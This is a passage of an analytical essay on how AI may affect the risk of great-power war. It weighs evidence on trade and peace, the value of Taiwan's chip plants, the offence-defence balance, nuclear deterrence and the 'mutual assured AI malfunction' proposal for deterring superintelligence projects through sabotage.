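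One solution is to estimate the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) did this in *Trade Does Promote Peace* and found that each reduces the other. Such estimates still depend on researchers correctly accounting for everything else that affects both.

A better solution is to find changes in trade that politics did not cause. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used the spread of air freight, drawing on data from 1962 to 2014. Aircraft helped trade most between countries whose sea routes were much longer than their air routes. Ships from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometres, for example, while the direct flight is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight changed trade between them little. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*,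 which one of the researchers co-wrote, doubling the trade between two countries reduced their risk of conflict by about 30 percent. The researchers found a similar result when they studied the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

This is the best evidence so far that trade itself promotes peace. Its main weakness is that aircraft carry people as well as goods. Air travel also helped diplomats, students and tourists most where the sea route was long, and their visits may account for some of the peace.

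Ahsan, Panza and Song, in *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, provide rare evidence about Europe's old great powers. They used changes in wind and tropical cyclones to isolate the effect of Atlantic trade on conflict from the mid-seventeenth to the early nineteenth century. Growth in this trade lowered the likelihood of a new conflict within Europe by about 14 percent, from a baseline of 2.3 percent. However, the same powers fought each other overseas for control of the trade.

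*Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) found a weaker effect. Using data from 1976 to 2014, Ito estimated that doubling trade is associated with a 0.05 percentage point fall in the chance of a dispute. Disputes occurred in only 0.44 percent of the observations, so doubling trade would lower the average risk to 0.39 percent by Ito's estimate and to 0.31 percent by that of Feng and colleagues. The effect appeared between democracies but was weaker or almost absent if either government was authoritarian, which is discouraging for the United States and China.

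Ito also tried to reproduce the most demanding tests by Martin and colleagues. One variable that should have been 0, 1 or 2 sometimes had values such as 5 or 8, and after correcting it Ito got no reliable result. The air-freight study now gives better evidence than Martin and colleagues' own causal tests for their conclusion that trade with a rival promotes peace.

None of these estimates includes the war in Ukraine. The invasion prompted Ito's study, but the data in that study and in Feng and colleagues' end in 2014. The war is hard for the liberal view to explain because Europe bought large amounts of Russian gas, and Russia risked losing those sales by invading. President Putin may have expected Europe's dependence on the gas to keep it from responding strongly. Trade between Russia and Ukraine had already collapsed after 2014, so war between the two fits the liberal view better.

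In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile such cases, arguing that dependence encourages peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. A state that expects a rival to cut off something vital may fight to secure it, and the more it depends on the rival, the stronger its motive. In 1941, the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which had bought most of its oil there. The embargo was meant to punish Japanese aggression without a war, but *The Safety Paradox* (Phillips and Méjean, 2026) notes that historians now argue it hastened Japan's attack. Trade figures from before the embargo would have suggested that Japan had a strong reason to keep the peace, even though that reason was disappearing.

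### Automation and the reasons to trade

Many countries import goods because foreign workers are paid less. Suppose the labour in a product costs 20 at home and 5 abroad, while shipping costs 6 and everything else costs the same. Importing the product saves 9 overall. If robots and AI then replace nine-tenths of the labour in both countries, the labour costs 2 at home and 0.5 abroad. Importing now saves only 1.5 in wages but still costs 6 in shipping, so a company would bring production home.

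If AI did this across the whole economy, it would remove one of the main reasons for rich and poor countries to trade. It would also weaken political support for peace, since an automated export industry has few workers who would vote to protect it.

But wage differences are only one reason countries trade. Rich countries with similar wages trade heavily with one another because buyers like variety and a specialised factory can serve the whole world. Automation also doesn't change which countries have mineral deposits. Early evidence suggests that robots can even increase trade. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that used more robots imported more from poorer countries. Cheaper production can help an industry expand and buy more parts. This may change once machines can make the parts as well, so automation is a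 reason to expect weaker trade ties eventually, but it doesn't show that they are already weakening.

### When supply becomes a weapon

Governments may cut economic ties before automation does. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can spy on its users or shut them out. In 2012, for example, Western governments had Iranian banks excluded from SWIFT, the messaging system that most international payments rely on.

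AI has hubs of this kind. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, although it approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip in December 2025, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. China has tightened export licensing for rare earths since 2023. Natalucci and Rebucci call its position in rare earths a "second-strike capability in the tech war", because China can respond to a cut in chip supplies with a damaging cut in rare earth supplies.

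Such a balance could discourage both sides from economic attacks, but it also gives each a reason to end its dependence on the other. If the United States built enough rare-earth processing of its own, it could cut off China's chip supply without fearing retaliation. China would foresee this and, as with a shift in military power, might use its advantage before losing it.

China is also trying to reduce its dependence on other countries. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to control everything needed for AI. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) likewise describes an effort that runs from chips to applications, though Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are more interested in practical uses of AI than in AGI.

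Governments can treat even a voluntary tie as a threat, as they have with American companies' use of Chinese AI models. In April 2026, two House committee chairmen began an inquiry into the practice (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026), starting with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. MeriTalk quotes a letter in which lawmakers wrote that companies adopting the models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In July the chairmen were still examining the models' implications for national security, cybersecurity and economic security (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that dependence on Chinese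 models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage.

These worries are reasonable, but acting on them could make war more likely. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the country that would lose more in a war has to concede more to avoid one. China's concessions were worth 0.2 percent of American consumption in the mid-1990s and had vanished by 2015, as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods. Cutting trade would strengthen the American position in negotiations, but it would also reduce the damage from a war and so give both countries less reason to settle. An American measure that raised the cost of importing from China by 25 percent would lower the chance of settling a dispute by about 3 percentage points.

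That figure is based on the assumption that in 2018 the two countries were certain to settle any dispute. On this assumption, the best American tariff is 8 percent, compared with 13 percent if war is ignored. If the chance of settling was 70 percent or less, some separation improves American security on balance, because the reduction in damage from a war outweighs the increased chance of one. A government that already expects war therefore has good reason to cut trade, even though doing so makes war more likely.

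### Taiwan as shield and as prize

TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. Some people see this as a "silicon shield" for the island, because an invasion would probably stop production and damage every large economy. Others think it makes Taiwan more tempting to seize. Lindsay (2024) notes in *The More Dismal Science* that plants like TSMC's may raise the stakes by making Taiwan more important to the United States.

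The two views make different assumptions about what a war would do to the plants. Suppose China and the United States dispute Taiwan's future, worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so both prefer any share for China between 40 and 60. If war would also destroy the plants, at a cost of 15 to each, the range widens to 25–75 and the plants act as a shield. If the plants would survive and were worth 50 to the winner, the prize grows to 150 while the range stays 20 wide. It shrinks from 20 percent of the prize to 13 percent, which leaves less room for overconfidence. (The example omits Taiwan's own government, which could reject a deal that both powers liked.)

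Taiwan's chip plants are fragile and depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so an invader would probably gain little by seizing them. Conquest might still benefit the invader in other ways. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the island's chip industry, and China would still have that claim if the plants were lost.

American export controls make Taiwan's chip plants less of a deterrent to China. If China could no longer buy the best chips from Taiwan, it would lose less if the plants were destroyed. Suppose it lost nothing. In the example where war destroys the plants, the bargaining range would then shrink from 25–75 to 40–75, because China would demand at least 40 instead of 25. The United States would bear most of the loss, and a Chinese government worried about American AI might even count that as a gain.

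Moving chip production to America, as with TSMC's plants in Arizona, reduces what the United States would lose if war stopped production in Taiwan. That makes an American threat to fight more believable, but it also gives the United States less reason to defend the island. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the American commitment to Taiwan is due to chips, and neither government can observe that directly.

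### Trade measures that would test the claim

Direct trade between the United States and China is a poor measure of how closely they are tied. That trade collapsed in 2025, but Baldwin (2026) found in *2025 Trade* that China largely rerouted its exports through other countries. A war could still stop those goods at their source. A better measure is the share of each country's consumption that depends on work done in the other, including work on parts that pass through third countries. If AI is deepening the ties, this share should rise even when direct trade falls.

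The value of trade alone can also be a misleading measure of dependence, since a shortage of cheap magnets may stop an expensive assembly line. For chips, rare earths and AI services, researchers could compare how long a country's stocks would last with how long it would take to replace the supplier. If stocks would last six months and a new plant takes five years to build, the country is exposed for four and a half years. If this gap shrank on both sides, the ties would be losing their power to deter war, whatever happened to total trade.

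Testing Copeland's theory requires a measure of how long people expect trade to last. Companies' behavior offers one, since they build factories in the other country and sign long contracts when they expect trade to continue, but stockpile supplies and sign short contracts when they expect it to break off. If he is right, crises should become more dangerous when long-term commitments fall while dependence on trade is still high.

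AI may also provide a natural experiment like the one from air freight. Machine translation should reduce the cost of trade more between countries with very different languages than between those that share one. If trade then grows faster between the countries with different languages, and their disputes decline relative to those between countries that share a language, AI will have strengthened peace through trade. Researchers would have to separate the effect of trade from the effect of people understanding each other better, perhaps by comparing industries that need a lot of translation with those that need little.

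## The view that defence and nuclear deterrence would hold

Unlike the arguments from trade, treaties and shared forecasts, the argument from defence does not require rivals to cooperate even a little. Two states that hated each other and shared no information would still stay at peace if neither could gain by attacking.

The argument is that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, and that it will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability because the major nuclear powers will each keep a secure second strike. A secure second strike is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, whatever the attacker does first.

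The two claims can conflict. A perfect missile shield would be a defensive weapon, but a state behind it could attack a nuclear rival without fearing retaliation. If AI favoured the defender in every kind of warfare, including missile warfare, the claim about defence would be true and the claim about deterrence false.

### Why strong defences should calm rivals

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic case for strong defences in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. It is worst when offence has the advantage, by which Jervis means that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

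Strong defences slow arms races. Suppose a state can restore its security by adding half as much force as its rival has just added. An increase of 100 units by one side leads to 50 from the other, then 25 from the first, and so on, until the race stops at about 200 in total. If each state has to add 1.2 times as much as its rival, 100 leads to 120, then 144, and the race never stops.

Strong defences also reduce the fear of surprise attack. If the first blow decides a war, a state that only wants to be left alone may attack because it thinks its rival is about to, whereas it is better off waiting if defenders usually win. Jervis points to 1914, when Europe's armies hurried to strike first but its navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in port. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, adds that easy conquest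 makes states less willing to negotiate and more secretive about their defence policy.

A lead in AI may change the balance of power without changing the balance between offence and defence. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, measures the offence-defence balance by the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and what it can expect from being attacked. A state that gets a new weapon before its rivals may do better in both cases, so the difference between them may stay the same.

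Suppose states A and B equally split a good worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, whoever attacks, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A then acquires military AI first, and would now win with probability 0.8 if it attacked and 0.85 if B attacked. Each state is slightly more likely to win when defending, yet A can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from attacking and will no longer accept 50. B has to hand over at least 20 to keep the peace. Defensive technology is therefore most likely to calm rivals if they acquire it at about the same time.

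### Prepared defenders against a brilliant attacker

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect strategist would often fail against a competent opponent, because armies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance along either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, no matter how intelligent it is.

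Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The German plan depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had understood it sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best one available, but it would still have been a gamble.

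Modern firepower also destroys forces that gather in one place. Defenders can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, so an attacker rarely breaks through. An AGI could find the route through such defences with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even that route to involve heavy losses.

Speed also gives a limited advantage, because the enemy responds to each innovation and destroys much of the equipment. If an army has 10,000 drones, loses a tenth of them every day and builds 500 a day, its fleet shrinks towards 5,000, however good the software is.

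In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war once several states have it. An army trying to take territory has to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit it. He sees no reason why the same improvements would help the attacker's covering fire as much. Defenders could also use more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

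This is a reasonable guess about two well-equipped armies, but it has exceptions. Fearon thinks one side might learn to disable the other's communications while protecting its own, which would help it attack until the other caught up. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

The supply limit may not last either. Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of AGI will come from using it to make weapons factories far more productive. If the factories in the example made 5,000 drones a day instead of 500, the force would grow towards 50,000.

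Strong defences can reward aggression, because an invader can use them to keep what it has seized. Jervis gives the example of the First World War, when Britain and France found it very hard to push the German army out of France. An invader that took an island or a border province before its rival could react might defend it with its own drones and mines, which the rival would then have to attack.

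### Building defences on purpose

Some technologists want to steer AI towards defence instead of waiting to see whether it favours attack or defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defence, among other things. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as secure software and better defences against disease. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that AI could make production fast enough for rivals to build defensive systems on a very large scale. The rivals would let each other see enough to confirm that the systems were defensive.

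However, many weapons can be used for both defence and attack. An interceptor in orbit can destroy a missile or a satellite, and software that finds flaws in a network can be used to repair it or break into it. Jervis thought that states could escape much of the security dilemma if they could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may make them harder to tell apart, because a software update can change what a drone does without changing how it looks.

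Even a purely defensive measure can help an aggressor. Fearon notes that biological warfare is held back partly by the risk that a state would infect its own population. A secret vaccine would remove that obstacle, whereas a vaccine shared with everyone would make the disease useless as a weapon. Buterin's proposal is therefore most convincing for protections that states can share with rivals, such as clean indoor air or repairs to widely used software.

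### Whether a first strike could disarm a nuclear power

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need a first strike that disarmed its rival, or a nearly perfect defence against the weapons that survived. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They consider three ways to stop retaliation: destroying the weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, and shooting down the missiles.

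The attacker has to destroy almost all of the other side's nuclear forces at once. Suppose it has 100 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, it has only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 percent chance against each target, there is nearly a one in ten chance that something survives, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

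The strike might be easier than this calculation suggests, because the attempts would not be independent. A sensor that could find one hidden submarine could probably find most of the others. The attacker's chances would then depend mainly on whether the method worked at all, and no state could be sure of that, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real arsenal. Winter-Levy points out that even testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war.

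The target can also keep changing the problem, often cheaply:

- A state can cover roads with netting, drive its missile launchers faster or build decoys. It can play recordings of a submarine under water to mislead sensors.
- It can disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks, a precaution called air-gapping. British submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for use if an attack has destroyed the country.
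- It can find another way to deliver the bombs if missiles no longer get through. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities.

To find every weapon, an attacker has to combine signals from many kinds of sensor into one accurate picture, a task called sensor fusion. According to Fearon, RAND researcher Edward Geist argues from results in computer science that no computer could do this well enough for a disarming strike, because the problem is too complex and too much information is missing. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern its worst cases, and an attacker may need only a good approximation in one real case. The missing information is a more durable obstacle, because better reasoning cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked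 up.

If a state's rivals can still retaliate after a nuclear first strike, greater wealth and a better army gain it much less. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AI could make the United States many times richer, and North Korea would still be very dangerous to invade.

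War between nuclear powers remains possible despite mutual vulnerability. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting more risk of escalation. The side that cares more may win, but either side may accept too much risk. The danger is greatest when both sides care intensely about the outcome, as they might over Taiwan.

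### Cheaper weapons and leaky shields

The opposing case is that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the state that builds missiles wins the arms race. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, while its rival still paid the old prices.

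The evidence for such large savings is weak. At two rocket companies that Pimpale examined, 31 to 51 percent of spending went directly on producing and launching rockets. If AI did all their research and administration for free, their costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Even a tenfold saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving, and the rival could still add decoys that cost much less than missiles.

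But a shield can matter even if some warheads get through, because it makes a first strike easier. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of them, 15 would be left, and a shield that stopped 80 percent of those would let 3 through. Without the shield, the strike would have to destroy 99 percent to leave only 3. So a state that builds a shield purely for protection still gives its rival a reason to fear attack.

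Experts disagree about how much such partial success would matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think losing even a few cities would be unbearable, so destroying nine-tenths of an arsenal would achieve little. The US government has long seen value in limiting damage, since losing 2 cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders take the second view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

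Warnings that deterrence is failing are older than today's AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No state attempted a disarming strike in between. This suggests that leaders need much more than a favourable estimate of success before they try one, though it does not prove that none could have succeeded.

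A commentary from LawAI argues that the winner of the race to build AGI will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. It also argues that if AGI threatens deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever wins the race, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### What leaders believe about a first strike

A disarming strike could cause a war even if it were impossible. In the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller argues that the pace of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe and expect about it. The collection's editors draw out the danger that a state which fears a disarming strike may attack first, even if its rival could never carry one out. (Attacks on AI projects themselves belong to the debate about the transition.)

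The impossibility of testing makes a state with a promising new weapon hesitate, but it is less reassuring for the weaker rival, because it also prevents that rival from proving that its own submarines are still hidden. AI could make this worse, since a state could use it to analyse existing satellite images far better without building anything that others would notice. The US Navy had a similar hidden advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s. Winter-Levy notes that it was at times much better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly recognise, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

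Fear can also lead to precautions that make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster and giving officers authority to fire without orders from the capital. A state might also launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack, which would protect its missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous. Each of these precautions would preserve the second strike but raise the risk of nuclear war by mistake.

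A widespread belief that attackers have the advantage has misled leaders before. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that many people before 1914 thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. In the war that followed, they favoured the defender. The commentary describes a similar belief today that AI gives the advantage to whoever strikes first.

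Mueller still expects deterrence to prevent most wars between great powers, because the harm they would do is obvious and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. He advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what the technology could do in war. The advice is sensible but, as he recognises, hard to put into practice, because AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous changes.

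### How well the theory has predicted wars

If strong defences prevent war, wars should be rarer when defence is stronger. The record since 1648 is mixed, but Fearon found two facts that fit the theory. Neighbours have fought each other much more often than distant states, and distance helps defenders. The great powers have also avoided war with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons.

Changes in conventional technology suggest, by contrast, that stronger defence does not make war less likely. Fearon took long wars of attrition between equals as a sign of strong defence, and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offence. By this measure, defence was stronger from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1914, yet wars in Europe were more frequent in the earlier period and, on average, bloodier.

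Fearon's explanation is that strong offence makes defeat more complete. A king who lost an eighteenth-century war might lose a border province, but a ruler who lost to a mass army after Napoleon might lose the throne. Strong defences can therefore make a limited war seem safe to start. The measure is weaker if nineteenth-century rulers, knowing that defeat could ruin them, started only the wars they expected to win quickly. Those wars would have been short because of the rulers' choices, so we could infer less about the technology from their length.

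Van Evera found strong support for the theory in a rough test on Europe after 1815. But, as Fearon objects, Van Evera counted diplomacy that restrained aggressors as part of the defence's advantage, and wars should be rarer anyway when states work to prevent them.

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, tested statistically whether shifts in the offence-defence balance predicted the number of wars and lesser military disputes over time. Their results also cast doubt on the theory, while other explanations of conflict did better. Such tests depend on a single estimate of the balance for the whole world, although the balance may differ from one pair of states to the next.

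Stronger defence may also not always leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two equal states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence is very strong, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They are worst off when the balance between offence and defence is intermediate, where deterrence takes a great many weapons and any wars are long and destructive. When offence is very strong, war is likely but short.

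If Bressler and colleagues are right, AI that helps defenders only a little could leave states worse off. Moving from a strong advantage for offence towards an even balance with defence would make their wars larger and longer, and only a further move towards defence would bring a cheap peace. The result depends partly on the assumption that the winner eliminates the loser and then no longer needs to arm, which is hard to imagine between nuclear powers.

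### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence about the first claim. Fearon notes that drones helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Both sides responded to drones quickly, and Weisiger mentions jammers aimed at particular drones and simple netting. This fits his view that no weapon gives one side an easy victory for long.

But drones also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenian forces had held for decades. This may reflect a change in the balance of power rather than in the offence-defence balance, because Azerbaijan exploited drones before its opponent did. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, both used them on a large scale. The comparison suggests that drones favour defenders when both armies have them, though two wars are too few to establish this.

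In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed long-range bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. The raid showed that cheap weapons can threaten an exposed part of a nuclear arsenal. It did not threaten Russia's submarines, and Russia could still retaliate. For Fearon, the raid also shows that a country can smuggle weapons past a powerful enemy's defences, which he thinks is one way a state could get around a missile shield.

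The war in Ukraine shows how drones perform when two large armies have both adapted to them, but not how thousands of fully autonomous drones would perform against an opponent without them. It also shows that a strong defence prevents a war only if the attacker expects that defence, and Russia's leaders did not.

### If AI found a weakness in widely used cryptography

AI could also help defenders by finding weaknesses before attackers do. Suppose an American AI company discovered a mathematical flaw in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If it told the US government first and kept its method secret, defenders could start replacing the flawed encryption before attackers learned how to break it.

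This head start would be most useful if a replacement already existed. Standards designed to resist quantum computers might work as replacements in some cases, but for other flaws there might be none. The head start could also be short, since another company or a foreign government might find the same flaw. If the flaw allowed anyone to read encrypted messages, new encryption would not protect messages that a rival had already recorded.

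It is also unclear who would count as a defender. The US government has to protect its own networks, but it also spies on other countries, and knowing about a weakness in widely used cryptography helps with both. If the Chinese government heard of the discovery, it might conclude that the US had learned to read its messages. Telling defenders first could therefore protect one country without reassuring its rivals.

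Nuclear orders may be safer from codebreaking than ordinary communications. Fearon suggested protecting them with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. No mathematical discovery can break a random code that is as long as the message and used only once. Armies could hardly print and deliver enough codes for all the data that thousands of drones and sensors exchange, so a weakness in cryptography is a greater danger to conventional defences than to the order to retaliate.

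## The view that the transition itself invites war

Most of the arguments so far concern a world in which advanced AI already exists and more than one power has it. The main opposing view is that the transition to that world could itself cause a war between great powers. Its supporters can accept that abundance, enforceable treaties and strong defences would keep the peace once they arrived. They fear that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage before then, and that a rival will fight to stop it.

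### What the lagging state stands to lose

In the two-period example, A attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If B built superintelligence, A's chance might fall to zero and stay there. Suppose the good is worth 100 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war keeps it for all remaining periods. A has an even chance of winning today and none from the next period on. By fighting now, A can expect half of the total, 500, minus the cost of the war. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most today's 100, because nothing could make B share later. A therefore attacks unless the war would cost it more than 400, two-fifths of everything in dispute.

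B might sincerely intend to share, since superintelligence could make it so rich that a generous payment to A would cost it relatively little. But once B had a decisive advantage, no other state could punish it for breaking its word, and A would depend on B's goodwill.

That goodwill is hard to judge in advance. Patell and Guest point out that how a government behaves while other powers limit it is a poor guide to how it would behave without those limits. Its leaders' aims may also change as domination comes within reach. A rival may even fear AI that the leading government does not control. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

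War could also break out because leaders fail to find a deal that both sides would prefer in time. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms run inside it, so rapid progress would let each side hide more and leave it less sure of what its rival can do. Leaders who misread their position might hold out for terms they could never get. A dictator who expected AI to replace the soldiers and officials he relied on might also care less about how a war would harm them. Better analysis and early talks about sharing the benefits of AI could reduce these dangers. They would do little for A in the ten-period example, because A already understands its position perfectly.

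### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the threat already exists, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists the steps they think states should take to keep this deterrence stable: talk to each other and verify what they are told, prepare ways to sabotage, build data centres far from where people live, and watch each other's progress.

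The proposal would give A a third choice besides major war and submission. A could disable B's AI project with a limited attack and preserve the balance of power. If B expected this, it would gain nothing by racing, and the two might agree to develop AI slowly together.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates that if the United States is ahead of China in AI, there is about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will restrain the United States. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying three estimates. The first is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. The second is a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. The third is a 60 percent chance that the United States, if attacked, will back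 down instead of risking a world war.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). An attack would not necessarily mean war, because Delaney expects China to start with the mildest measures, such as cyberattacks on training runs or hired criminals who cut fibre-optic cables. Killing researchers, firing missiles at data centres and using nuclear weapons are progressively less likely, but these are the cases in which a limited attack could grow into a war.

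Delaney also gives reasons why China might hold back. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might find the losses from subduing China too great, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. And because AI progress offers no obvious point at which to strike, the United States could add computing power in small steps without ever giving China a clear reason to attack. Delaney replies that a threat can work without a precise trigger. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

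Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the attack, so each state has a reason to hurry. His most important objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires both countries to stay ready to strike first.

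### Telling a bid for dominance from an ordinary data centre

To use sabotage as a deterrent, a state has to know when its rival is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and attack. Or it might overlook a new kind of model and act too late.

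Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than leading American models cost. Work spread over many laboratories is also harder to follow. Spies sent to monitor a project may also steal its methods, so the project's owner will treat them as thieves. A state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to publish false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

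False alarms could be common even if intelligence were good. Suppose one in twenty large AI build-ups is a real attempt at dominance, and analysts correctly classify nine in ten of both the real attempts and the harmless build-ups. Out of 1,000 build-ups, they would flag 45 of the 50 real attempts, but also 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About two in three alarms would be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects.

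If each side knows that the other may attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise part of this problem and want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Delaney is more confident that China would notice in time, because American companies probably cannot keep its spies out, progress has been fairly steady, and a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to react. A gradual campaign of sabotage would also let the two sides negotiate before anyone fired a missile. This is a fair reply to the claim that observation is impossible, but it does less to address false alarms, because a cyberattack launched by mistake can still provoke retaliation.

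### What leaders would have to believe

Fear of a rival's growth is common, and preventive wars over new technology are rare. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to such a war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement. According to the newsletter Import AI, it identifies four variables:

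- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. A leader who doubts any of this has less reason to attack. An attack would prevent less if growth will be modest, and catching up may be better than fighting when a rival's advantage will be brief.

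Whether a rival attacks depends as much on the attack's chance of success as on the likelihood of domination. In the earlier example of reassurance, a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 30 by fighting, so it attacked once it thought domination more than 30 percent likely. That assumed the attack was certain to prevent domination. If the attack has only an even chance of doing so, the rival attacks only when it thinks domination more than 60 percent likely. If the attack's chance of success is below 30 percent, the rival never attacks, even if it is sure that domination is coming. Sabotage that delays a project by six months may not count as success, since the same threat then returns and the victim is on guard.

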